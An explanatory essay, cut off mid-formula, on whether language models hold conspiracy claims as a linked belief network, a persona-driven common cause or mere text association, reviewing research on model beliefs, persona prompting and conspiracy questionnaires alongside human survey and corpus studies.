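# Do language models represent conspiratorial worldviews as structured belief networks?

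## What a network of conspiracy beliefs in a model would be, and how to test for one

A conspiracy theory explains events as the result of a secret plot by powerful people, and its believers keep to it even when other explanations have better support. People who accept one conspiracy theory tend to accept others, and psychologists disagree about whether the beliefs support each other or share a common cause. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text by believers, debunkers and everyone in between, and the same clustering appears in their output.

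If someone tells a capable model that a speaker thinks NASA faked the Moon landings, and then asks what the speaker thinks of vaccines, the model will probably guess that the speaker distrusts them. Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) used much the same design with lists of conspiracy statements in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, and the models agreed more with other conspiracy statements.

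This is a sensible guess about people, but it is much less clear what it reveals about the model. The model might store the two claims as beliefs that support each other, so that losing one weakens the other. It might have inferred that the speaker is a conspiracy theorist and predicted what else such a person would say. Or the two claims may have appeared on the same web pages so often that the model associates one with the other. Anyone who wants to remove such beliefs from a model needs to know which explanation is right. If the beliefs support each other, correcting one should weaken those linked to it. But if the model produces the claims by imitating a conspiracy theorist, it will still be able to produce more of them after individual claims are corrected.

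### Prompts, activations and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits its input, the prompt, into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and transforms it. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations.

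How it computes them depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers that developers adjust in training. In the first and longest phase, they give the model a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the actual next token. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller set of texts. Companies use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and experimenters can use it to make a model assert a claim they choose.

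An experimenter can change the prompt, the activations or the parameters. Steering, the usual way to change activations, adds a chosen direction to them while the model runs. Both prompting and fine-tuning can get a model to assert that NASA faked the Moon landings, but only the effect of fine-tuning lasts after the conversation ends, because fine-tuning changes the parameters.

### What it would take for a model to believe something

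Some researchers deny that models have beliefs. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything because it fundamentally only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans track the truth about many things as a by-product. Training a model to predict text could likewise produce a model that tracks what is true, because this helps it predict text. The reply rebuts an argument that models could not have beliefs even in principle, but it isn't evidence that they do, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that they may not.

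"Belief" is shorthand for a claim that a model asserts, defends, reasons from or internally represents as true. A model can do one of these without the others, so it matters which of them a study measured. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) defines belief by behaviour, counting a model as believing a claim if it presents the claim as true, can give grounds for it and builds on it in further reasoning. Herrmann and Levinstein require an internal representation, for a practical reason. The standard way to find out what a person really thinks is to offer a bet, but a model has no use for money. An experimenter can instead inspect and alter every number inside the model.

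They propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like, all of them matters of degree. Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. Coherence requires it to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is rephrased. For example, a model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent the negation as false. Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic. Use requires that the representation help determine the model's output.

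A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide. Herrmann and Levinstein re-tested other researchers' truth probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to separate true statements from false ones. Its accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the set included negated sentences. Whether a model uses a belief is the hardest condition to check, because it requires an intervention. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that a model's belief could be read from its upper layers, but altering the belief there did not change what the model recommended. Similarly, a probe that finds a conspiracy claim marked "true" inside a model would not show whether the model uses that belief.

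Even a representation that met all four conditions would not amount to a network of conspiracy beliefs. Coherence covers logical relations such as negation and conjunction, but a person can believe that the Moon landing was faked and deny that vaccines contain microchips, or the reverse, without contradiction. The link between the two beliefs would have to be looser, such as the inference that if NASA could keep up a lie that large for decades, the health agencies could too.

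The philosopher W. V. Quine's image of a web of belief fits this kind of link better than logic does. A person can revise beliefs near the edge of the web without changing much else, but revising a more central belief forces changes to the many beliefs connected to it. Sokol and colleagues distinguish centrality from certainty, since a person can be quite sure of something that no other belief depends on. They treat the belief that the Moon landings happened as fairly central, because anyone who gives it up must also distrust much of recorded history and science, along with the institutions behind those records. If a model's claims formed such a web, changing that one claim inside the model should change many related claims.

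### Whether one degree of belief predicts a model's answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) makes the objection that models have no beliefs testable without looking inside the model. If a model has a belief about some unknown, a single number, its degree of belief, should predict its answers to many different questions that depend on that unknown. If its answers depend almost entirely on how each question is worded, no single number will predict them.

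They took 500 cases in each of three domains. The unknown was whether a patient has chronic kidney disease in the first, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf in the second, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher in the third. They gave each model 16 prompts per case. One prompt asked for a probability as a number, and two asked for an answer on a graded scale. The other thirteen asked for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to test the patient, some with stated betting odds or stated penalties for each kind of mistake.

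Their statistical model gives each case a hidden degree of belief z between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no prompt,

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β greater than 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and α and β are specific to the prompt. A higher degree of belief therefore always makes "yes" more likely, and prompts differ only in how high the bar is and how sharply the answers switch as z passes it. The restriction is essential: with flexible enough functions, one number could encode any behaviour whatever. Having fitted α and β on a training set, Smolin and Wilder took new cases, inferred z from the answers to some of the prompts, and predicted the answers to the rest.

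The predictions were good for highly capable models, with a concordance index (the share of pairs that the predictions put in the right order, where 0.5 is chance) between 0.8 and 0.95, and they explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variance. Weaker models scored much lower. For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate even for kinds of decision and whole domains left out of the fitting, and the answer to a plain request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. The weaker models also showed framing effects, often needing a higher degree of belief to answer "yes" when the prompt presented the same decision as a bet.

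Smolin and Wilder themselves say that a sceptic can accept all these figures and still deny that they are evidence of belief. But anyone who thinks a model's answers have no consistent view behind them has to explain why one number predicts those answers so well.

It is unclear how far this applies to conspiracy claims, since none of the domains involved any. Smolin and Wilder also dealt with one unknown at a time, so they did not test whether a model's belief about one thing affects its belief about another. They did find that a model's beliefs depend partly on the conversation. When they had a model reason about a case several times and then asked for a probability, differences in the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Similarly, a prompt that sets up a conspiracy theorist could produce conspiracy beliefs that last for one conversation and are little guide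 to what the model believes at other times.

Asking a model why it holds a claim is also an unreliable way to settle the question. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each described by four graded attributes. A simple statistical model of these choices correctly predicted 80.4% of new ones. However, the language models named the same decisive attribute as the statistical model only 61% of the time. So if a model explains that it doubts vaccines because NASA lied about the Moon, its explanation is weak evidence of a link between the two claims.

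### Three accounts of why the claims go together

A belief network is a set of claims linked so that changing one changes the others linked to it. On the network account, conspiracy claims in a model are linked directly and support each other, so a prompt that mentions the Moon hoax makes the model more likely to endorse the vaccine claim. If an experimenter changes the Moon claim inside the model, the vaccine claim should change too.

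In the common-cause account, the claims rise and fall together because one variable drives them all, perhaps distrust of institutions or a character the model adopts. A prompt that mentions the Moon hoax still raises the vaccine claim, but through an inference about the speaker. Changing only the Moon claim inside the model would not affect the vaccine claim. An experimenter would have to change the shared variable to shift the vaccine claim, and that would shift the Moon claim too.

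Distrust makes these two accounts harder to tell apart, because "the authorities lie" can itself be a claim in a network. The difference is the direction of influence. If believing in the Moon hoax makes a model more distrustful, and that distrust makes it doubt vaccines, the Moon claim influences the vaccine claim indirectly. If distrust produces both claims and neither affects distrust in return, distrust is a common cause.

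The remaining account is text association, which holds that the claims appear together in outputs only because they appear together in the training text. If so, mentioning the Moon hoax should make talk of microchips more likely no matter who holds the view, even when the prompt quotes a debunker refuting it. The effects of editing the Moon claim inside the model should spread, if they spread at all, to passages with similar words and topics, whether or not the claims bear on each other.

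This crude form of the account is easy to refute. It fails if a model predicts that the debunker will also reject the microchip claim. A subtler version lets the model use the whole prompt, including the fact that the speaker is a debunker, and it predicts the same responses to prompts as the common-cause account. The two accounts differ only about what is inside the model. Only the common-cause account requires an internal variable that moves all the conspiracy claims together, however they are worded.

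### A worked example

Suppose one speaker in ten in a population is a believer. Believers endorse each of two claims with probability 0.8: A, that NASA faked the Moon landings, and B, that vaccines contain microchips. Everyone else endorses each with probability 0.05. Within each group the two endorsements are independent, so no link joins A and B. These figures are invented, but they imply that 12.5% of speakers endorse each claim, which is realistic. In a 2021 survey of 1,134 US adults, described in Lawrence Hamilton's *Conspiracy vs. Science* (Carsey School), 12% agreed that the Moon landings did not happen and 9% that COVID-19 vaccinations implant microchips to track people.

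The share of speakers who endorse B is

P(B) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125,

and P(A) is the same. The share who endorse both is

P(A and B) = 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.06625,

so among the speakers who endorse A, the share who also endorse B is

P(B given A) = 0.06625 / 0.125 = 0.53.

Learning that a speaker endorses A more than quadruples the probability of B, although A has no influence on B. This is because A is strong evidence that the speaker is a believer, raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.64.

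A different population has no believers in it. In this population, 12.5% of speakers endorse A for assorted reasons, and endorsing A itself makes people more likely to endorse B. Of those who endorse A, 53% come to endorse B, compared with 6.7% of those who don't. The shares who endorse A, B, and both are the same as in the first population, so no survey of these two claims could distinguish the populations, however many people it covered.

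Telling the two populations apart requires an intervention. Forcing A false means making every speaker reject A without directly changing anything else about them. In the first population, the believers remain believers and still endorse B at their usual rate. In the second, nobody accepts A any more, so nobody can come to endorse B because of it.

| Probability of B | Common cause, no link | Link from A to B |
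|---|---|---|
| Nothing known about the speaker | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Speaker turns out to endorse A | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Speaker turns out to reject A | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| A forced true | 0.125 | 0.53 |
| A forced false | 0.125 | 0.067 |

The intervention has to be done on A and B separately. If the only link went from B to A, forcing A false would leave B at 0.125, the same result a common cause would give. Under the network account, the claims support each other, so forcing either one should change the other.

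### Why a prompt is not an intervention

Telling a model that a speaker endorses A belongs in the second row of the table, where the columns agree, because the prompt gives information about the speaker without changing anyone's beliefs.

There is a theory of language models behind this reading. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the agent likely to have written the text so far, including that agent's beliefs and goals, and that these inferences then shape what the model writes. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put a similar idea into an equation. For a character c and a prompt x,

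odds of c after reading x = prior odds of c × P(x given c) / P(x given not c).

In the worked example, the prior odds of a believer are 1 to 9. Hearing A multiplies them by 16 (0.8/0.05), giving odds of 16 to 9, or a probability of 0.64. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, text in the prompt supplies the multiplier, while steering the activations changes the prior odds. If steering raised the prior probability of a believer from 0.1 to 0.5, the probability of B would rise from 0.125 to 0.425 before the prompt mentioned any claim, and the probability of A would rise too.

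They tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by giving it up to 128 sample answers in the style of characters such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and steering it at various strengths. The equation's predictions for settings left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. None of the characters was a conspiracy theorist. The result gives some support to the common-cause account, since many answers shifted together as if one variable controlled them. But the equation was built with only one such variable, the target character versus everything else, and a good fit doesn't rule out links among the individual statements.

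Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, show that experimenters can go wrong by treating a change to a prompt as an intervention. They asked a GPT-4o model to play a shopper and varied the price of 40 grocery products while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. A higher price also raised the model's guesses about what the shopper had paid last time and what a rival product cost. As the price went up, simulated purchases rose and then fell, whereas demand from real people fell steadily. The model had used the price as evidence about the shop. Gui and Toubia attribute this to an ambiguity between two probabilities, written in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(B | A) is the probability of B when A happens to be the case, and P(B | do(A)) is the probability of B when someone makes A the case. A bare prompt can mean either, and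 a model trained mostly on records of what people happened to do will tend to estimate the first.

Their remedy is to tell the model about the experiment, for instance that the price was drawn at random. This reduced the prediction error in every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. The same could work for a conspiracy prompt. An experimenter might write that a speaker has lost the belief in the Moon hoax through an accident that affected nothing else, and ask what the speaker now thinks of vaccines. That question is unambiguous, but it still asks the model to predict a person, so the answer would show how the model expects people's beliefs to be connected. The only way to find out whether claims are linked in the model itself is to change one there.

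### Changing one claim inside the model

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) did this for ordinary factual claims. They took small models of about 100 million parameters, adjusted the parameters until the model reversed its true-or-false answer for one claim, and checked which of its other answers changed. They repeated this for each claim to build what they call a belief graph, with an arrow from each claim to every other claim whose answer changed as a result.

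The graphs were dense. One set of 10,444 claims had 1.88 million arrows, close to 2% of all possible ones, and another set of 8,642 claims had 9.71 million, about 13%. Hase and colleagues could see no reason why some claims were connected and others were not, and the pattern looked essentially random. The models were tiny by present standards, so the result should not be taken to describe current ones. It does show that a shift in claim B after an edit to claim A is, on its own, weak evidence of a meaningful connection between them. A test should also compare B's shift with the shifts in claims unrelated to A after the same edit.

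It is also hard to keep the edit narrow. Fine-tuning a model on documents that debunk the Moon hoax, in order to force A false, may also teach it to write like a debunker. B would then fall even if the two claims were connected only by a common cause, because the training had changed that cause along with A. Experimenters can check for this by measuring whether the model's general distrust, or its answers as other characters, changed too. If neither changed but B still shifted more than unrelated claims did, a link from A to B is the better explanation.

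## What surveys of people and collections of conspiracy texts show

The network account began as a theory about people. For *Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (1994), the sociologist Ted Goertzel surveyed 348 residents of southwestern New Jersey by telephone about ten conspiracy theories of the day. Most respondents thought several were at least probably true, and those who believed one were more likely to believe others. Goertzel suggested that believers have a "monological belief system", in which each theory serves as evidence for the rest. For example, someone who thinks the government had one public figure murdered will more easily believe that it had another murdered, and the second belief then makes the first seem more plausible.

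A common cause could explain the survey's results just as well. Belief in conspiracy theories was correlated with distrust of other people, insecurity about work, and anomia, a sense of not belonging in society. Any of these could make people receptive to conspiracy theories in general.

### Theories that contradict each other

Researchers can separate the two explanations by asking people about theories that cannot both be true. For example, the belief that Princess Diana faked her own death does not support the belief that she was murdered. If people who lean towards one also lean towards the other, something other than direct support must connect the two beliefs.

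For *Dead and Alive* (2012), Wood, Douglas and Sutton surveyed 137 psychology students. The more the students agreed that Princess Diana faked her death, the more they agreed that business enemies of her companion's family had killed her. The correlation was 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In a second study, conducted in the weeks after US forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, 102 students rated the theory that he was still alive and the theory that he was already dead before the raid. These ratings correlated at 0.21. The students also rated how far the US government seemed to be hiding something about the raid. When Wood and colleagues controlled for that suspicion, the relation between the two theories almost disappeared.

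They concluded that each conspiracy theory draws support from a higher-order belief that the authorities deceive the public, and not directly from other conspiracy theories. The structure they described is closer to a network with a hub than to a common cause. They borrowed a model from the philosopher Paul Thagard in which claims that fit together raise each other's credibility and claims that conflict lower it. Influence runs in both directions, so a person who accepts several theories comes to see the authorities as deceitful, and this makes the next theory more believable. Their data can't distinguish a hub from a common cause, because in either case the correlation between theories disappears once the analysis holds suspicion fixed.

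Many researchers took the finding as proof that conspiracy theorists believe blatant contradictions. Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, disputed that reading, along with Goertzel's idea of a monological system. The most damaging criticism, though, is that ratings of two theories can correlate because people reject both. Suppose 100 people rate two theories from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eighty answer 1 to both, ten answer 3 and 2, and ten answer 2 and 3. The correlation is 0.76, although nobody agrees with either theory.

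To test whether this explained the result, van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, asked 7,641 people in four studies to rate contradictory theories (28 pairs in all) and to say whether they believed the official account of each event. The correlation between belief in one theory and belief in its rival was 0.40 overall and 0.43 among people who believed the official account. Among those who rejected it, the correlation was −0.13, so believing one theory did not generally make them more likely to believe its rival. For pairs that disagreed about whether somebody was dead or alive, the correlation in this group was −0.25. Among the exceptions was a Dutch sample in which, for people who rejected the official account of climate change, believing that it doesn't exist correlated with believing that it exists but humans don't cause it (0.33).

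So there is little reason to think that conspiracy theorists systematically believe Diana to be both dead and alive. The negative correlations also suggest that people notice when two theories conflict, which a general readiness to believe in conspiracies would not explain on its own. That inference is uncertain, because anyone who rejects an official account probably believes some alternative. Among such people, those who reject one alternative are more likely to accept the other, which lowers the correlation regardless of how the beliefs influence each other.

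Van Prooijen and colleagues suspect that people who reject every conspiracy theory also inflate the correlations between compatible theories. The same could happen when language models answer questionnaires. If a model rejects nearly every theory under most prompts, its ratings may correlate strongly, but we would learn little from that about what happens when it accepts one.

### One factor or many links

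Psychologists have also tried to settle the dispute by fitting statistical models to whole questionnaires. In a one-factor model, each person has a single hidden score, such as the strength of their conspiracy mindset, a general readiness to accept conspiracy theories whatever their subject. Each belief depends on that score and on influences of its own. The correlation between beliefs i and j is then

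r(i, j) = λ(i) × λ(j),

where λ(i) measures how strongly belief i depends on the hidden score. A network model has no hidden score. It joins two beliefs with a line if they still correlate after the analysis controls for all the others.

Published correlations show how a one-factor model can fail. In *Conspiracy theory and cognitive style*, belief in conspiracy theories about the Apollo 11 Moon landing correlated at 0.49 with belief in those about Diana and at 0.51 with belief in those about the World Trade Center. Belief in theories about Marilyn Monroe correlated at 0.42 with belief in the World Trade Center ones. If one factor explained all four beliefs, these figures would fix the correlation between Diana and Monroe:

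r(Diana, Monroe) = 0.49 × 0.42 / 0.51 = 0.40.

The actual correlation was 0.61. Perhaps the belief that Monroe was murdered supports the belief that Diana was murdered. But the excess correlation could also come from a second, narrower common cause, such as an interest in celebrities. A network model can represent the excess with one extra line, whereas a one-factor model cannot represent it.

In the best-known comparison of the network and single-factor models, *Why are beliefs in different conspiracy theories positively correlated across individuals?* (2022), Williams, Marques and colleagues gave 1,553 American adults a questionnaire about specific conspiracy theories. They applied a test designed to distinguish the two models, and also measured how well each reproduced the observed correlations. The network model did better on both, by criteria they had registered in advance.

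This is good evidence against a single factor, but weaker evidence that the beliefs support each other, since several overlapping causes would also make a one-factor model fit poorly. There are signs of such causes in *Do Conspiracy Beliefs Form a Belief System?*, where Enders, Uscinski and colleagues analysed answers about 27 theories from two US national surveys and found several dimensions of belief, with subgroups inside them. Stasielowicz also points out in *Stability of Network Models Linking Personality to Conspiracy Mentality* (2026) that a network fitted to answers from a single point in time can suggest causes but can't establish them.

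Researchers disagree about which result would support Goertzel. *Do COVID-19 Conspiracy Theory Beliefs Form a Monological Belief System?* reports that a single factor summarised the correlations among beliefs in 11 theories about the pandemic, and presents this as strong support for a monological system. By the standard of Williams and colleagues, the same result would count against one. Researchers now use "monological" for both the network account and the common-cause account, so a paper that reports a monological belief system may be evidence for either.

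Sometimes a general variable seems to account for most of a correlation. *Denialist vs. warmist climate change conspiracy beliefs* covers conspiracy beliefs on opposite sides of the climate debate. In one of its samples, the two kinds correlated at 0.24, even though people who denied human-caused climate change tended to accept one kind and reject the other. General conspiracy belief correlated with both, at 0.56 for denialist beliefs and 0.34 for warmist beliefs. Controlling for it with the standard partial correlation formula reduces the 0.24 to about 0.06. This is close to what a common cause predicts, but a hub would produce the same drop.

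Interviews give another reason to doubt that all believers share one outlook. *Beyond "monologicality"?* (Franks, Bangerter and colleagues, 2017) combines media documents, field observations and interviews with believers. It describes a worldview with six dimensions: the nature of reality, the self, the outgroup, the ingroup, political action and the future. It sorts believers into five types by their positions on these. Many believers described a personal journey of conversion, felt part of a community and were optimistic about change, unlike the isolated, cynical figure that Goertzel's correlations suggest. However, believers often distrust researchers, so those who agreed to talk may have been unusually sociable.

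### Following believers over time

If one belief leads to another, a person who starts to believe the first should later move towards the second. Researchers can look for this by surveying the same people repeatedly, which comes closer to an intervention than a single survey does.

Williams, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Does Developing a Belief in One Conspiracy Theory Lead a Person to...*, followed 498 people for seven months and then another 978 for thirteen. Their statistical model separated each person's usual level of belief from monthly changes around it, then estimated whether someone who believed one theory more than usual in one month tended to believe another more than usual in the next. Because the model compares people with themselves, a stable trait such as lifelong distrust can't produce such a link.

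On average, an increase in one belief predicted an increase in others. But most of the effects were only a few hundredths of a point on a scale from 1 to 5 (Dolan, 2025, *New research supports the "rabbit hole" model of conspiratorial thinking*). In the first study, the average of the 90 effects of one theory on another was statistically significant, but no single effect was significant after correction for the number of tests.

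Even this small effect is in doubt. *Inconclusive evidence for causal effects between beliefs in conspiracy theories* reanalyzes the same data with other standard models of change. Depending on the model, belief in one conspiracy theory appeared to increase belief in others, decrease it, or have no effect. A common cause that varies over time is also hard to rule out. Medical Xpress' *COVID-19 conspiracy theories could be a 'gateway' to belief in more conspiracies* (2022) describes a study in which Americans who believed more strongly in COVID-19 conspiracy theories later believed more strongly that fraud decided the 2020 election, even after adjustment for their initial tendency to believe in conspiracies. The first belief may have led to the second, but a loss of trust in the authorities during the pandemic would produce the same pattern.

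Such studies have little change to explain. Bale (2026), in *Investigating the Stability of Conspiracy Mentality versus Specific Conspiracy Belief*, analysed 25 monthly surveys of 986 people. Stable differences between people accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in specific conspiracy beliefs and 91% of the variation in conspiracy mindset. This fits poorly with the view that a stable mindset produces specific beliefs that come and go with events, since the specific beliefs were, if anything, more stable than the mindset. But the gap is small, and Bale warns that it may reflect the questionnaires. People's beliefs also rarely change enough on their own to show whether a change in one causes a change in another. An experimenter who can change a belief inside a language model doesn't have to wait for it to change on its own.

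### Links between conspiracy web pages

Language models learn mostly from text, so how conspiracy theories occur together on web pages may affect them more than how people combine belief in those theories. Miani, Hills and Bangerter (2022), in *Interconnectedness and (in)coherence as a signature of conspiracy worldviews*, studied this in LOCO ("language of conspiracy"), a collection of 88 million words. They had searched Google for 39 subjects of conspiracy theories, such as 9/11, COVID-19 and the death of Diana, and collected 23,937 pages from conspiracy websites and 72,806 from other websites.

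They drew one network for each kind of page, linking two of the 39 subjects whenever a page mentioned both. The conspiracy network was denser, and its links were less orderly. To check that this didn't depend on their choice of subjects, they had an algorithm sort the vocabulary into 100, 200 or 300 topics, each a group of words that tend to appear together. They then linked topics that tended to occur on the same pages. They also measured how far each page concentrated on a few topics, how many words its paragraphs shared with each other, and how closely its wording matched other pages of its kind. For the last measure, they left out pairs of pages from the same website or about the same subject, because these would have resembled each other anyway.

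| Measure | Conspiracy pages compared with others, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Links per subject | +0.97 |
| Links per topic | +0.30 to +0.33 |
| Concentration on a few topics | −0.29 |
| Shared wording between paragraphs of a page | −0.68 |
| Shared wording with other pages of the same kind | +0.96 |

Conspiracy pages therefore shift between topics more and are less cohesive internally, yet they resemble each other more. Miani and colleagues attribute this to an overarching worldview in which any event becomes further evidence of deception. They attribute the similarity to writers reusing the same language of deception, doubt, group loyalty and negative emotion whatever the subject. A further study in Miani's thesis, *The content and spread of conspiracy theories* (2023), had a compatible result, finding that conspiracy texts were more original and more wide-ranging in meaning than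 other texts, but less variable.

In *The Conspiracy Frame*, Hills (2024) uses "conspiracy frame" to mean a higher-order belief that could bind such different events together. He proposes studying it at two levels, the coherence of each conspiracy theory and the connections between theories. This distinction is useful because theories can be densely connected even when the individual texts are poorly organised.

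The corpus is better evidence of a shared frame than of mutual reinforcement. A link in these networks means that a page mentions two subjects, not that it gives one as a reason to believe the other. The choice of the 39 subjects also makes links more likely on conspiracy pages, because a conspiracy website has far more reason than a newspaper to mention 9/11 in an article about Diana. Even so, at least 71% of conspiracy pages mention only one of the subjects, since every page mentions at least one and the average for conspiracy pages is 1.29. The average for other pages is 1.07.

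### What a model could learn from such pages

Developers train language models on the same kinds of web pages that LOCO contains, though LOCO itself is not the training set of any particular model. During training, a model learns patterns that help it predict the next token, and conspiracy pages contain several such patterns.

The simplest pattern is that some subjects appear together. A conspiracy page that has mentioned 5G and Bill Gates is more likely than most pages to go on to mention vaccines. A model can learn this from the words alone, which is all the text-association account requires. But most of the pages mention only one of the 39 subjects, so joint mentions would give a model limited help with claims that rarely appear on the same page.

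The shared style of the pages would help more. If pages about unrelated events use the same language of deception, a model that recognises this language in the opening lines can predict how the rest of the page will treat almost any event. This would require an internal variable for the kind of writer or page, as the common-cause account proposes. Such a variable would also let a model connect the Moon hoax with vaccine microchips even if it never saw both on one page. If the types of believer that Franks and colleagues describe write differently, a model might instead learn several conspiratorial characters, and claims would then cluster by character rather than all varying together.

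A model could learn the structure that the network account describes only from text that gives one plot as a reason to believe in another. Miani and colleagues did not count such arguments. The low overlap in wording between paragraphs is weak evidence that many pages present several theories without arguing from one to another, because shared wording is a crude measure of argument. Even where such arguments are common, a model might learn them only as things that believers write, and use them only when imitating a believer.

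## Questionnaires and persona prompting

Early language models sometimes repeated conspiracy theories without being told to play a believer. In *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation*, Levy, Saxon and Wang (2021) had OpenAI's GPT-2 continue neutral openings such as "The Earth is", 20 times each, on 17 subjects of well-known conspiracy theories. Human raters judged that nearly 10% of the continuations from the largest version tested (762 million parameters) affirmed a theory, compared with just over 1% from the smallest (117 million).

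When Levy and colleagues made GPT-2's output less random, so that it kept closer to the most likely words, the model produced more conspiracy theories about six subjects in particular, including the Moon landing, 9/11 and the flat Earth. They took this as a sign that the model had memorised those theories most deeply. The text-association account would predict this unevenness, since some theories appear far more often in training text than others. But each prompt covered only one subject, so the results can't show whether a model that affirms one theory becomes more likely to affirm another.

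Researchers use questionnaires to test the same model on many claims. In *Behind the Screen*, Weber, Rutinowski and Pauly (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two questionnaires that psychologists use to measure conspiracy mindset, 100 times each. On one of them, the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale, the models averaged 2.31 and 2.44 out of 5, close to the average of 2.22 in a sample of 208 people. GPT-4's average varied widely by topic, from 1.41 on items about hidden aliens to 4.18 on items about the suppression of information.

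Weber and colleagues also told the models to answer as someone with extreme political views. GPT-4's average agreement with conspiracy claims rose to 3.59 in a far-left role and 4.12 in a far-right one, and GPT-3.5's rose to 3.91 and 2.92. Links among the conspiracy claims alone can't explain these increases, because the political label didn't give the models a conspiracy claim to start from. The models more likely inferred what kind of person holds extreme views and predicted that person's answers.

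### The survey by Corso and colleagues

Corso and colleagues conducted the most direct study of conspiracy mindset in language models. They pooled four psychological questionnaires, removed duplicates and kept 126 statements. Most are general claims, for example that secret groups control politics, and few concern a particular theory such as the Moon hoax. They used an algorithm to group the statements by similarity of meaning, then merged the groups into five clusters. Three coders then checked every assignment and settled their disagreements by discussion.

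| Cluster | Number of items | Average score with no persona (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is hidden from the public | 47 | 3.8 |
| There are no coincidences | 8 | 3.4 |
| Secret groups hold power and control | 40 | neutral or lower |
| Science and technology deserve mistrust | 23 | neutral or lower |
| UFOs and aliens | 7 | 2.2 |

(The published cluster sizes add up to 125, one short of the total.)

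They added two control sets. One consisted of "red herrings", odd questions that survey designers use to catch people who aren't paying attention. The other came from a questionnaire on open-minded thinking, which measures how willing someone is to consider other opinions and contrary evidence.

The models were Gemma 3, a version of Gemma 3 without its safeguards, Qwen3 and Mistral Small, all open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt told the model to predict a score from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement) and then justify it. Each item had a separate prompt, which kept a model from matching its answers to earlier ones. Such matching is a risk when items share a conversation. When Weber and colleagues gave GPT-4 two personality questionnaires in one conversation, the correlation between agreeableness and "dark" traits was −0.66 in one order and −0.82 in the other.

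### What the baseline scores measure

Corso and colleagues interpret the scores in the table as moderate agreement with some core conspiracy beliefs. They suggest that developers train models to reject explicit claims, such as those about aliens, while a general conspiracy mindset is harder to target. The Gemma model without safeguards agreed most, which supports this suggestion. Qwen3 agreed least.

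But many of the statements are reasonable. About half the pool comes from *Measuring Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (Brotherton, French and Pickering, 2013), which started with 75 statements and kept 15 for the finished scale. One of the 75 is "The government keeps many important secrets from the public", which is true of any government with an intelligence service. Another source of items has the same problem. In *The Conspiracy Mentality Scale*, Stojanov and Halberstadt (2019) found that their items measured both belief in conspiracy theories and rational scepticism. GPT-4 scored 93% on scepticism and 62% on conspiracy belief when Weber and colleagues gave it that scale.

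Ordinary respondents agree with such statements too. In *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* (2013), Bruder, Haffke and colleagues asked 1,640 people, in English, to rate how likely five claims were on a scale from 0 to 10. The claim that the public never hears about many very important events averaged 8.00, and the claim that politicians usually hide their true motives averaged 8.12, both about 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The claim that secret activities often connect seemingly unrelated events averaged 4.69, or about 2.9. The respondents were volunteers, and some found the study through online forums, so they may have been unusually interested in conspiracy theories. Still, a model that scores 3.8 on "truth is hidden" isn't necessarily more conspiratorial than the people who fill in these questionnaires. Corso and colleagues acknowledge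 that their comparisons with people are indirect.

The instruction to *predict* an answer makes the scores even harder to interpret. A model could give an answer as its own or predict a typical respondent's answer. If typical respondents choose 4, a model's 4 may just be an accurate prediction. The baseline therefore measures predicted agreement and is weak evidence about what the models themselves would assert, let alone what they represent as true.

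### Habits of agreeing and disagreeing

In most conspiracy questionnaires, agreement is always the conspiratorial answer. A respondent who tends to agree with anything will therefore look like a conspiracy theorist. Personality questionnaires often avoid the problem by including items that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool".

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used such items to separate a trait from a habit of answering. In their model, the expected answer to an item is

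x = m + k(θ − m) + b,

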